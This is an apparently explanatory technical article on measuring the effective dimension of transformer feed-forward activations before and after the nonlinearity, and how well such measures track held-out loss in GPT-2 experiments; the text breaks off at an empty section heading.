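# Pre-activation and post-activation measurements as diagnostics of transformer generalisation

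## The two measuring points and how their geometry is measured

A transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, has a large share of its parameters in feed-forward networks (FFNs). An FFN processes each piece of text separately and contains one nonlinear step. A researcher can record the FFN's internal values just before that step (pre-activation) or just after it (post-activation), then measure how many dimensions those values occupy. If this count tracks the model's prediction error on new text, it may be a useful diagnostic for monitoring training or comparing designs early. But the two measuring points often give very different counts, and one may track the error closely where the other does not.

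Most of the direct evidence comes from one group at New York University. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) tracked the geometry of FFNs during training in language models of 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their companion papers supply much of the rest. These models are small by present standards, and the findings may not carry over to much larger ones.

### The feed-forward network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, is updated as it passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer collects information from other tokens and adds its output to the vector. Then the FFN, which processes each token separately, adds its own output. Usually a normalisation layer rescales the copy of the vector that each component takes as input. In the smallest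 version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose design many of these experiments use, d is 768 and there are 12 blocks.

With x for the vector that the FFN reads, the plain form is

FFN(x) = W_down σ(W_up x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W_up widens x from d entries to D, typically four times as many (3,072 in small GPT-2). The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately, and W_down narrows the result back to d. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, which many models leave out. The two measuring points lie on either side of σ:

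pre-activation: z = W_up x + b₁

post-activation: a = σ(z)

This layout has hardly changed since 2017. *Transforming Rank* (2026) lists only two changes in practice, the position of the normalisation layer and the choice of σ. Three choices of σ matter here. ReLU is max(0, z), which keeps positive entries and sets negative ones to zero. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also called Swish, is z/(1 + e^(−z)). ReLU, GELU and SiLU map +1 to 1, 0.84 and 0.73, and −1 to 0, −0.16 and −0.27. All three shrink negative values far more than positive ones.

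Both vectors have D entries, but z can vary across tokens in at most d directions, however large D is, because it is a linear function of x plus a constant. In small GPT-2, that means 768 directions out of 3,072. The nonlinearity removes this limit because it bends each coordinate separately, which moves the points off the flat d-dimensional surface they lay on. A higher count of directions after σ therefore partly reflects the limit on z.

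Variation in z affects the rest of the model only if it changes a, the input to W_down. For example, an entry of z that varies between −5 and −1 across tokens contributes a lot of variance before a ReLU and none after it.

### Gated networks have two vectors before the nonlinearity

Many recent models use a different FFN, in which one linear map controls another. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions of it, which share the form

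FFN(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With SiLU as σ this is SwiGLU, and with GELU it is GeGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

The post-activation is still easy to define as the product that W_down takes as input, but the pre-activation is ambiguous because W_gate x and W_up x are both outputs of a first linear map. Jha and Reagen record only W_gate x, and they define the pre-activation the same way in their earlier work on FFN width.

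The multiplication is also nonlinear. Shazeer tested a "bilinear" layer that drops σ and just multiplies W_gate x by W_up x. Doubling the layer's input quadruples its output, so the layer is still nonlinear. In models of equal size and computation, it had a held-out log-perplexity (prediction error on unseen text, lower is better) of 1.648, against 1.677 for the plain ReLU network.

A before-and-after comparison in a gated FFN therefore mixes two operations and leaves out one of the inputs. If W_gate x hardly varied between tokens, the gate would act as a fixed set of multipliers, and the post-activation would be a rescaled copy of W_up x. Any rise in dimension from "before" to "after" would then come from W_up x, which the comparison doesn't measure separately. The published correlations for gated models use this comparison, so they are harder to interpret than those for ungated models.

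### From activations to an eigenspectrum

Let h stand for the vector at either measuring point. The researcher records h for N tokens, computes the mean vector μ, and forms the covariance matrix

C = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ (hₙ − μ)(hₙ − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix is a D-by-D table of how the entries of the activations vary together. Its eigenvectors are D perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one of them. The eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, form the eigenspectrum. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives the shares p₁, p₂, …, which add up to 1. The measures below depend only on these shares, so they stay the same when all activations are multiplied by the same number.

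For example, suppose a spectrum has four eigenvalues: 4, 2, 1 and 1. The total variance is 8, and the eigenvalues account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of it.

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 64/(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22, or 2.91, so the four directions count as roughly three. The measure is also common in neuroscience. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also writes it as the squared trace of C over the trace of C², which can be computed without finding the eigenvalues.

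Spectral entropy (SE) is the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 1.21 in the example, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, for an even spread over four directions. The exponential of the entropy, called the soft rank, expresses it as a number of dimensions, here 3.36.

Eigenvalue early enrichment (EEE) measures how concentrated the spectrum is in its largest eigenvalues. *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler, 2022) introduced it after showing that two common measures of spread failed on synthetic data of known shape. One of them, average cosine similarity, could not distinguish a few tight clusters from an evenly filled sphere when the clusters lay symmetrically around the origin. EEE adds up the differences between the running total of the shares and the running total for an even spread, then multiplies the sum by 2/D. In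 the example, the running total is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1, and an even spread would give 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. The differences add up to 0.625, so EEE is 0.31.

| Measure | Formula | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | All variance in one of four directions | Even spread over four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR (hard rank) | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 2.91 | 1 | 4 |
| SE | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.21 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Soft rank | e^SE | 3.36 | 1 | 4 |
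| EEE | (2/D) · Σₖ (p₁ + … + pₖ − k/D) | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0 |

The highest possible EEE is 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of directions. This is 0.75 for four directions and almost 1 for the thousands in a real FFN.

### Hard and soft rank

PR and soft rank belong to one family. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, define an effective rank for every positive order α, from the entropies that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961:

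R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 2 this is PR, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the soft rank. As α increases, weak directions count for less and the result depends increasingly on the strongest ones alone. For the example spectrum, the effective rank is 3.66 at order 0.5, 3.36 at order 1, 2.91 at order 2 and 2.36 at order 5. It approaches 1/p₁, which is 2, as α grows without bound.

The soft rank is never smaller than PR. With each share weighted by its own size, the log of PR is minus the log of the average share, and the log of the soft rank is minus the average of the logs of the shares. The log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, and the minus signs reverse this inequality. The two measures are equal only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same.

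The choice between PR and the soft rank hardly matters with four directions, but it can matter a great deal with thousands. If one direction holds half of the variance and 1,000 others share the rest evenly, PR is almost exactly 4, while the soft rank is 63. The soft rank is higher because it responds to the long tail of small eigenvalues. PR cannot rise above 4 however many weak directions are added, because a single share of one half caps it. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, call PR the hard rank because one spike limits it and small eigenvalues barely affect it.

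The same paper shows that the soft and hard ranks grow at different rates as trained networks get wider. It varies the FFN width of LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and fits a power law to each post-activation rank. The soft rank grows almost in proportion to width, with exponents of about 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87. The hard rank grows more slowly, with exponents of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41, and its fits are much noisier. Saying how many dimensions a layer uses therefore means little without specifying both the order and the measuring point.

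### Comparing the spectra before and after

The reinjection ratio compares the two measuring points by dividing the effective rank after the nonlinearity by the effective rank before it. It is called PR gain when PR is the measure of effective rank. The ratio shows how much the effective rank grows, but it can be large simply because the starting value is small. For example, a layer that goes from 10 dimensions to 300 has a ratio of 30, while one that goes from 200 to 800 has a ratio of 4 but ends up with far more dimensions.

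The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how different the two spectra are in shape. Write p for the shares before σ, q for the shares after it, and m for their midpoint (p + q)/2. Then

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is zero when the spectra are identical and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. It has no sign, so a high value can mean that the spectrum became either flatter or steeper.

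None of these numbers contains information about directions. The formula pairs the largest eigenvalue before σ with the largest after it, the second with the second, and so on, whichever way the corresponding eigenvectors point. A nonlinearity that moved all the variance into new directions but kept the same shares would score zero. Jha and Reagen's code computes eigenvalues without eigenvectors, so its results show that variance is spread over more directions after the nonlinearity, but not which ones. They do not establish that the FFN reawakens inactive directions, as Jha and Reagen describe it.

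### What centring removes

The covariance formula first subtracts the mean vector μ. Skipping this step gives the uncentred second moment, which equals C + μμᵀ (*The Geometry of Updates*, 2026). The extra term adds to the second moment only along the direction of the mean. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the leading eigenvector of uncentred data then tends to line up with that direction.

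Centring may matter little before the nonlinearity, but the mean is usually large afterwards because σ suppresses negative values and keeps positive ones. For example, if 3,072 independent units have standard normal pre-activations, ReLU gives each post-activation a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. With centring, every direction has the same variance and PR is 3,072. Without centring, the same activations give a PR of just under 10, because the direction of the mean has an eigenvalue of about 489, against 0.34 for each of the others.

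This largely reconciles two seemingly contradictory results. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) found that post-activations have a very low stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. They proved that it is bounded by a small constant in randomly initialised networks, and they observed values far below the maximum of 3,072 while training a GPT-style model. Yet Jha and Reagen report a median post-activation PR of about 1,000 in a GPT-2 with FFNs of the same width. Davis and Drusvyatskiy do not centre their activations, and stable rank measures concentration using only the largest eigenvalue, which places it at the highest-order end of the Rényi family. In the ReLU example above, the uncentred stable rank would be 3.1.

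NerVE's main formula and implementation notes subtract the mean, but the pseudocode in its appendix does not. With the mean subtracted, the offset b₁ has no effect on the spectrum before the nonlinearity, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the covariance unchanged. The offset can still change the spectrum after σ considerably, because it helps determine which inputs to σ are negative.

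### What it means to track generalisation

In this area, saying that a metric tracks or predicts generalisation usually means that it correlates with held-out loss. Held-out loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens of a text the model did not see in training, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. For example, the standard GPT-2 in *NerVE* reached a perplexity of 2.714 on Python code, a loss of almost exactly 1.

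The usual statistic is Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship between two series is to a straight line. Higher rank tends to go with lower loss, so the values are mostly negative and a strong correlation is near −1. Jha and Reagen use it in two ways.

In the within-run version, each data point is a checkpoint, a copy of one model saved during training. The correlation shows whether the metric and the loss move together over time. This is a weak test because loss falls through most of a normal run, so any quantity that rises steadily, such as the number of training steps, will correlate with it. A high within-run r makes a metric a plausible monitor, but it does not show that the metric provides information beyond the loss curve.

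The across-model version takes one data point from each finished model and compares final metrics with final perplexities. This better shows whether the metric can rank alternatives, which is what a designer wants to know. In *NerVE*, each such correlation uses eight models that differ in FFN width. Wider models can use more dimensions and usually predict better, so width alone could produce a strong correlation. With only eight points, one unusual model can also shift r noticeably.

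Neither version concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error that statistical learning theory studies. A metric that tracks this gap can rank models in the opposite order to one that tracks held-out loss. For example, a model with a training loss of 3.0 and a held-out loss of 3.1 has a smaller gap than one with losses of 2.0 and 2.4, but the second model predicts held-out data better.

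Held-out loss is an imperfect guide to performance on other tasks. Of the eight FFN types that Shazeer compared, GeGLU had the lowest held-out log-perplexity, at 1.633. But after fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it ranked fourth, with an average score of 84.12. A gated ReLU variant scored highest, at 84.67, despite a higher log-perplexity of 1.645. The order among the top few is uncertain, because Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once, and scores in an earlier study with the same set-up varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Still, a metric that ranked these models perfectly by loss would not have put the model with the best GLUE score first. Jha and Reagen caution that their metrics "do not directly predict downstream task quality".

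## Small examples in which the nonlinearity raises, lowers or keeps the dimension

Whether the nonlinearity raises the effective dimension depends on how the neurons' values relate to one another and where they lie relative to zero. The pre-activation spectrum captures only part of this information. A few examples with normally distributed variables, which can be worked by hand, show why. Here, a neuron is one entry of the FFN's hidden vector, and g is a standard normal variable that takes a new value for each token.

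### One variable feeding many neurons

Suppose g feeds D neurons, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, so each pre-activation is either g or −g. The vector of pre-activations moves along a single line as g changes, so its covariance matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue and PR is 1.

ReLU turns g into g₊ = max(0, g) and −g into g₋ = max(0, −g). As in the earlier centring example, each of these has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of 0.341. Their product is always zero, because g cannot be positive and negative at once. Their covariance is therefore minus the product of their means, −1/(2π), or −0.159. For two variables with equal variance, the eigenvalues are the variance plus and minus the covariance, here 0.182 and 0.5. Having D/2 copies of each neuron multiplies both eigenvalues by D/2, which does not affect PR:

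PR = (0.5 + 0.182)² / (0.5² + 0.182²) = 1.64

The difference g₊ − g₋ is g itself, and the sum g₊ + g₋ is |g|. ReLU therefore keeps the original direction and adds a second one that carries the absolute value.

If all D neurons instead have weight +1, the pre-activation spectrum is the same as before, with one eigenvalue of size D and the rest zero. But every post-activation is g₊, so PR stays at 1. Two layers can thus have equal spectra before the nonlinearity and different ones after it, so no formula based on the pre-activation eigenvalues alone can predict the result.

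PR also depends on the choice of σ. In the layer with mixed signs, GELU gives a PR of 1.67, slightly above ReLU's. Tanh leaves PR at 1 because tanh(−g) = −tanh(g), so the activations still lie along one line.

### Independent neurons and offsets

The 3,072 independent units in the centring example kept their full PR after ReLU. Any number of independent neurons with the same distribution will keep their full PR under any σ whose output varies, because the post-activations are also independent with equal variances.

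Offsets can break this balance. Take ten independent neurons with unit variance, one with no bias and nine with a bias of −2. The biases do not change the pre-activation covariance, which remains the identity matrix with a PR of 10. After ReLU, the neuron without a bias has a variance of 0.341. Each of the other nine is zero unless g exceeds 2, which happens for 2.3% of tokens, and its variance is only 0.0057. The neurons are still independent, so these variances are the eigenvalues:

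PR = (0.341 + 9 × 0.0057)² / (0.341² + 9 × 0.0057²) = 1.32

The reinjection ratio is 0.13, so the nonlinearity has removed most of the dimension. This happens because the neurons have different biases. If all ten had a bias of −2, PR would stay at 10.

This can also happen in the many models that omit the bias vector b₁. A neuron has the same kind of offset whenever its value W_up x has a nonzero mean over tokens, and centring removes that mean from the pre-activation spectrum.

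### A general rule for Gaussian pre-activations

For normally distributed pre-activations, a single formula gives the whole post-activation covariance matrix. It uses the Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins he₁(x) = x, he₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2 and he₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6. When x is a standard normal variable, each polynomial has variance 1 and none correlates with any other. The nonlinearity is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

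σ(x) = c₀ + c₁ he₁(x) + c₂ he₂(x) + …

The Hermite coefficient c_k is the average of σ(g) he_k(g) over the standard normal variable g.

Take two standard normal variables X and Y with correlation r. By Mehler's lemma, the average of he_j(X) he_k(Y) is r^k if j = k and zero otherwise. Joudaki and Hofmann (2024), in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to follow how similar two inputs remain as they pass through a random network. The lemma applies equally to two neurons measured over many tokens. If the pre-activations have zero mean, unit variance and correlation matrix R, then

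C_post = Σ c_k² R^(k), summed over k ≥ 1

where R^(k) is R with each entry raised to the k-th power. The sum leaves out k = 0, because c₀² is the squared mean, which centring removes.

For ReLU, c₁² is 0.25, c₂² is 0.080, c₃² is zero and c₄² is 0.007. The squares from k = 1 onwards add up to 0.341, the variance found above.

The first example provides a check. Its R contains +1 for two neurons with the same weight and −1 for two with opposite weights. Odd powers leave R unchanged, and even powers turn every entry into +1, giving the all-ones matrix J. The odd terms add up to 0.25 and the even ones to 0.091, so C_post = 0.25 R + 0.091 J. R and J each have one nonzero eigenvalue, D, and the corresponding eigenvectors are perpendicular. The nonzero eigenvalues of C_post are therefore 0.25D and 0.091D, and PR is again 1.64. If all weights are +1, R and all its powers equal J, so PR stays at 1.

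The formula also shows why the dimension tends to rise. Raising a correlation between −1 and 1 to a higher power brings it closer to zero, while the ones on the diagonal stay at 1. Under ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43 and one of −0.5 becomes −0.31. When all neurons have the same variance, PR depends only on these correlations:

PR = D² / Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ²

This follows because the sum of the squared eigenvalues of a covariance matrix equals the sum of its squared entries.

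PR cannot fall in this setting. The magnitude of the sum Σ c_k² r^k is at most Σ c_k² |r|^k, an inequality that *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) lists among its basic facts. Since |r|^k is at most |r|, the nonlinearity cannot increase the magnitude of any correlation. PR can therefore fall only outside this setting, such as when neurons have unequal means or variances, or when their values are not Gaussian.

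Giving neurons different biases is one way to get such a drop. A lemma in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) extends the series to variables with different shifts. Each neuron has its own coefficients c_k(b), which are the coefficients of σ(x + b) for its bias b, and the covariance of neurons i and j is Σ c_k(bᵢ) c_k(bⱼ) rᵢⱼ^k. For ReLU with a bias of −2, as in the example with ten neurons, the squared coefficients add up to 0.0057, compared with 0.341 at zero bias.

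The linear share of σ, which is c₁² divided by the sum of all the squares from k = 1, measures how close σ is to a linear function. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, subtract this share from 2 and call the result isometry strength. Their value for ReLU implies a linear share of 73%. GELU's is 72%, so the two functions should expand similar Gaussian inputs by similar amounts. Joudaki and colleagues proved that in very wide random networks with normalisation, a smaller linear share makes the representations of different inputs perpendicular in fewer layers. In image classifiers with up to about ten layers, activation functions with higher isometry strength also trained faster, but this relationship disappeared in deeper networks.

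### The ceiling before the nonlinearity

In a real FFN, z varies in at most d directions, so its covariance matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. PR cannot exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because if there are m of them, (Σλ)² is at most m Σλ². LayerNorm lowers the limit from d to d − 1, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's entries. After the nonlinearity, PR can reach D if there are enough tokens.

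Jha and Reagen report a median post-activation PR of 1,002 for GPT-2. PR cannot exceed 768 before the nonlinearity, so any layer that reaches 1,002 must have a PR gain of at least 1.3, even if its pre-activation uses all 768 directions equally. Layers vary widely around the median, with a median absolute deviation of 354.

The Hermite rule can be used to estimate how much of this expansion occurs without training. Suppose x is spread evenly over 768 directions, and each of 3,072 neurons has a random weight vector of length 1 and no bias. The pre-activations of two such neurons have a squared correlation of 1/768 on average, so the formula for equal variances gives a pre-activation PR of about 615. ReLU shrinks the correlations to about 73% of their size, which raises PR to about 975. GELU raises it to about 993.

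An untrained layer can thus have a post-activation PR close to the trained model's median. This is probably a coincidence, since trained pre-activations are far from evenly spread. Still, a PR near 1,000 does not by itself show that the layer has learned anything.

### What random-matrix theory says about the added dimensions

Random-matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, has several results on layers of the form σ(Wx) with random weights W. According to *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights* (2025), Péché showed that the spectrum of such a layer matches that of a linear layer plus independent Gaussian noise. The linear part corresponds to c₁ in the Hermite series, and the noise represents all the higher terms together.

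Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, work out what happens to individual large eigenvalues, or spikes, which often carry the signal in data. They scale σ so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1, and write b for its average slope. Averaged over the random neurons, an eigenvalue λ of the matrix of similarities between inputs becomes

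b²λ + (1 − b²)

The eigenvalues average about 1, so this pulls each one towards 1 and flattens the spectrum. For tanh, b² is about 0.93, so an eigenvalue of 10 becomes 9.37 and an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 0.07. With a finite number of neurons, random variation then spreads the eigenvalues out again.

A flatter spectrum can accompany either a weaker or a stronger signal, depending on what the weights have learned. In the random networks that Wang and colleagues analysed, a spike can disappear among the other eigenvalues, and a surviving spike becomes less aligned with the class labels at each layer. After 50 steps of training, however, alignment could increase with depth.

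The linear-plus-noise model misses features that depend on squares or absolute values. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, with data in four clusters centred at u₁, −u₁, u₂ and −u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular. The clusters at ±u₁ belong to one class and those at ±u₂ to the other. No linear rule can separate the classes, but a rule that compares the absolute values of the projections on u₁ and u₂ can.

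With 5,000 points, 15,000 input dimensions and 15,000 random neurons using a scaled ReLU, the two leading directions after the nonlinearity showed the four clusters clearly but still did not separate the classes. Cranston and colleagues proved that a direction aligned with the labels can appear if the signal is much stronger, if the weights already contain a suitable learned component, or if the number of samples grows with the square of the input dimension. All three cases require a nonzero coefficient c₂, which excludes tanh.

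The PR of a random layer thus rises mainly because of terms that act like noise for a linear readout. The new directions may also contain something useful, depending on the data and the weights, but PR does not distinguish useful directions from noise-like ones.

### More dimensions do not mean more information

The post-activation a = σ(z) is a fixed function of the pre-activation z, so it cannot contain information that z lacks. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between a and any quantity y, such as the next token, is at most the mutual information between z and y.

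In the first example PR rises from 1 to 1.64, even though the post-activations still depend on the single number g. The pairs (g₊, g₋) lie on two half-lines that meet at a right angle, so it takes two dimensions to contain them. PR rises because it measures how many directions the points spread in, and the bend adds a second direction.

The nonlinearity changes how much a linear map can extract from the neurons. Before ReLU, a weighted sum of the neurons can only give a multiple of g, but after ReLU it can also give |g| or any other function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. W_down is a linear map, so a rise in PR can make existing information easier for the model to use.

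Information can also be lost without a drop in PR. When all weights are +1, ReLU sends every negative g to zero. Half of the tokens then have identical post-activation vectors, but PR is 1 both before and after the ReLU.

The random layer with 3,072 neurons is a more extreme example. Without biases, about 1,536 neurons are active for each token, more than enough to recover the 768 coordinates of x. With a bias of −2 on every neuron, only about 70 are active for each token, too few to recover x. The layer has lost information, but its post-activation PR has tripled to about 2,970, close to the maximum of 3,072, because the neurons are active so rarely that they hardly correlate.

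### Generalisation before and after ReLU

If a higher dimension helped on its own, error should fall wherever the nonlinearity raises PR. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) measured error and PR before and after each ReLU in a small network (*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*). They generated 40 hidden variables, scrambled them with a random three-layer network, and trained a second network on 500 yes/no tasks, each of which divided the space of hidden variables with a random flat boundary.

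To test a layer, they drew new data and 300 new tasks. For each task they fitted a linear readout to 300 labelled examples and measured its error on 700 others. They set the readout's weights by the Hebb rule, which multiplies each example's activations by its label of +1 or −1 and averages the results.

They also derived a formula for the average error of this readout:

error = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2p q² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

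Here p is the number of labelled examples, and PR is the participation ratio of the layer's activations. q measures how strongly the activations covary with the hidden variables overall. f is high when different hidden variables occupy perpendicular directions with equal variance, and s is high when unrelated variation stays out of those directions. Raising PR, q, f or s lowers the error if the other terms stay the same.

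In the trained network, the other quantities did not stay constant. Each ReLU raised PR sharply and also raised f, but it lowered q. Each linear layer lowered PR and raised q. The error changed only slightly between most linear layers and the ReLUs that followed them. This can happen because PR appears in the formula only in the product q² PR, which is almost unchanged if PR doubles while q falls by 29%.

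A jump in PR across a nonlinearity is therefore weak evidence that the representation has improved. During training, however, PR rose in every layer as the error fell, with the largest rises after the ReLUs. The dimension measured at one point in the network can track performance during training even though the difference between two points does not.

Even at a fixed measuring point, a higher PR is not always better. Wakhloo and colleagues used the same theory to derive the spectrum that gives the lowest error for a given number of examples, p. The best representation concentrates variance in the most informative hidden variables when p is small and spreads it more evenly as p grows, so the best PR rises with p.

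Their analysis of recordings from two macaque monkeys also shows that PR alone does not rank representations. Activity in V4, a mid-level visual area, had a lower PR than the pixels of the images the animals saw, yet readouts from V4 had lower error than readouts from the pixels.

These results come from small networks without attention and from a readout much simpler than a trained W_down. They measure how well a layer supports learning new tasks from few examples, which differs from a language model's held-out loss. They show that the change in PR across a nonlinearity doesn't always predict the change in error, but not how often this happens in transformers.

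### The activation function also shapes what the layer learns

The worked examples hold the pre-activations fixed and change only σ. In training, σ also affects the gradients and therefore the weights that produce the pre-activations. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) found that this effect can be large.

Networks with one hidden layer learned to sort four random clusters of points into two classes of two clusters each, whether they used tanh or ReLU, but the geometry of their hidden layers differed. Tanh networks mostly represented the class and discarded differences between the clusters within it. ReLU networks preserved much more of the arrangement of the inputs. During training, other ways of grouping the same clusters, which the networks had not been trained on, became easier to read from ReLU layers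 and harder to read from tanh layers.

This happens because gradient descent multiplies each input's contribution to a neuron's weights by the slope of σ at that input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. A neuron therefore learns only from inputs that already activate it and may specialise in one cluster. For tanh, the slope is small wherever the neuron responds strongly in either direction. This limits specialisation within a class, and the neurons align with the difference between the classes.

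Alleman and colleagues tested this account by altering ReLU. When they capped its output at 1, so that it levelled off on both sides, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off at both ends seems to matter more than the shape near zero.

The contrast also appeared in networks with five and ten hidden layers and in convolutional image classifiers, but its size varied and it did not always hold. When the classes were not linearly separable at all, one hidden layer could not produce a representation organised by class with either function. More noise in the training data made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

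The study did not compare PR before and after the nonlinearity, and it did not include GELU. Like ReLU, GELU levels off only on the negative side, so the contrast with tanh does not predict how GELU and ReLU models will differ. Models trained with different activation functions also learn different weights, so a difference in their post-activation spectra is not due to the functions alone. Separating the two causes would require applying both functions to the same recorded pre-activations.

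## GPT-2 at eight feed-forward widths

In the main experiment of *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen compared the two measuring points in a language model throughout its training. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code from GitHub, in sequences of 128 tokens, for about 41,000 steps. They varied only the FFN width D, from 1d to 8d (768 to 6,144 entries). The standard model has a width of 4d.

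At intervals during training, the researchers recorded the output of W_up and the input to W_down in every block for a full batch of text. They computed a covariance matrix for each of the two measurements from the same tokens, so differences between the two spectra cannot come from the text.

### What changes across the nonlinearity

In the standard GPT-2 with GELU, SE and PR were higher after the nonlinearity than before it, and EEE was lower. Variance that had been concentrated in a few directions was spread across many more. The JS divergence between the two spectra was largest in a band of layers, where it reached about 0.27 out of a possible 0.69. The ReLU model showed the same pattern.

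SE, PR and EEE are all computed from the same eigenvalues, so their agreement counts as one finding rather than three. Jha and Reagen note that SE and PR often move together during training because both change when the whole spectrum flattens.

SE and PR levelled off earlier with ReLU than with GELU, where they rose more gradually but post-activation PR ended higher. In a layer with random weights, GELU and ReLU give almost the same PR (993 and 975 in the earlier estimate), so most of any larger gap between the trained models probably comes from their learned weights.

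Jha and Reagen connect GELU's higher PR with its lower perplexity, 2.714 against 2.774 for ReLU. A loss difference of 0.022 between two models is too little evidence to establish a relationship.

### Correlations with loss during a single run

For each width, Jha and Reagen correlated the metrics with held-out loss across the checkpoints of the GELU model:

| FFN width | SE before | SE after | PR before | PR after |
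|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d | −0.98 | −0.84 | −0.97 | −0.85 |
| 2d | −0.98 | −0.84 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| 3d | −0.99 | −0.86 | −0.98 | −0.94 |
| 4d | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| 5d | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| 6d | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.97 | −0.95 |
| 7d | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| 8d | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

At every width, the pre-activation metrics correlated more strongly with the loss than the post-activation metrics did. The gap was largest for SE. At the standard width, a straight-line fit on SE accounted for 98% of the variation in loss (r²) when SE was measured before the nonlinearity and 76% when it was measured after.

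The ordering was less clear in the standard-width ReLU model. SE again correlated more strongly before the nonlinearity (−0.992 against −0.924), but PR's two correlations were nearly equal (−0.957 and −0.945). EEE correlated more strongly after the nonlinearity (0.980 against 0.936). Its correlation is positive because a more top-heavy spectrum goes with a higher loss.

Jha and Reagen write on their project page that all four of their metrics correlate with loss at a magnitude above 0.92. The printed values for the ReLU model fit this, but in the GELU models the correlation between post-activation SE and loss never exceeds 0.87 in magnitude.

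Jha and Reagen also suggest that an FFN needs some extra width before its post-activation PR correlates well with loss, because the correlation strengthens from −0.85 at 1d to −0.93 at 2d. Only the narrowest model supports this, and its post-activation SE correlates with loss at least as strongly as the 2d model's.

### Why two unrelated curves can correlate

A metric can correlate strongly with loss simply because both change steadily during training. In an invented run, the loss falls towards its final value in proportion to e^(−t/4), where t is the training time in thousands of steps, and an unrelated quantity rises towards a plateau as 1 − e^(−t/6). With evenly spaced checkpoints over 40,000 steps, their correlation is −0.98.

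If the unrelated quantity rises more slowly, as 1 − e^(−t/15), the correlation is −0.87. These two values are about the same as those for SE before and after the nonlinearity in the GELU models.

Both invented quantities rise whenever the loss falls, so a rank correlation with the loss, which uses only the order of the values, would be −1 for both. Pearson's r differs between them because it moves closer to zero when one of the two curves being correlated levels off much later than the other. Even the step count would have an r of −0.69 with the loss in this run. Its r is not closer to −1 because the step count keeps rising at the same rate after the loss has flattened.

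The published gap between the pre- and post-activation measurements could therefore be a difference in pace. The ReLU model gives this some support, since its post-activation SE levelled off earlier than the GELU model's and correlated more strongly with loss (−0.924 against −0.87). But PR's correlations were nearly equal in the two models (−0.945 and −0.94), so pace may not be the whole explanation.

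A stricter test would correlate the changes in dimension and loss from one checkpoint to the next. If the metric carries information about loss beyond the shared trend, an unusually large rise in dimension should coincide with an unusually large fall in loss. Comparing several runs at the same step would remove training time as a common cause. Jha and Reagen report correlations only for the original series.

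They recommend the metrics as a diagnostic that needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes text without updating its weights. But held-out loss also needs only a forward pass, and it measures prediction error directly. The loss is a single number for the whole model, whereas each spectrum describes one layer, so a spectrum might still show where in the network a problem started. The correlations above do not test this, because each one summarises all twelve layers.

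### Correlations across finished models

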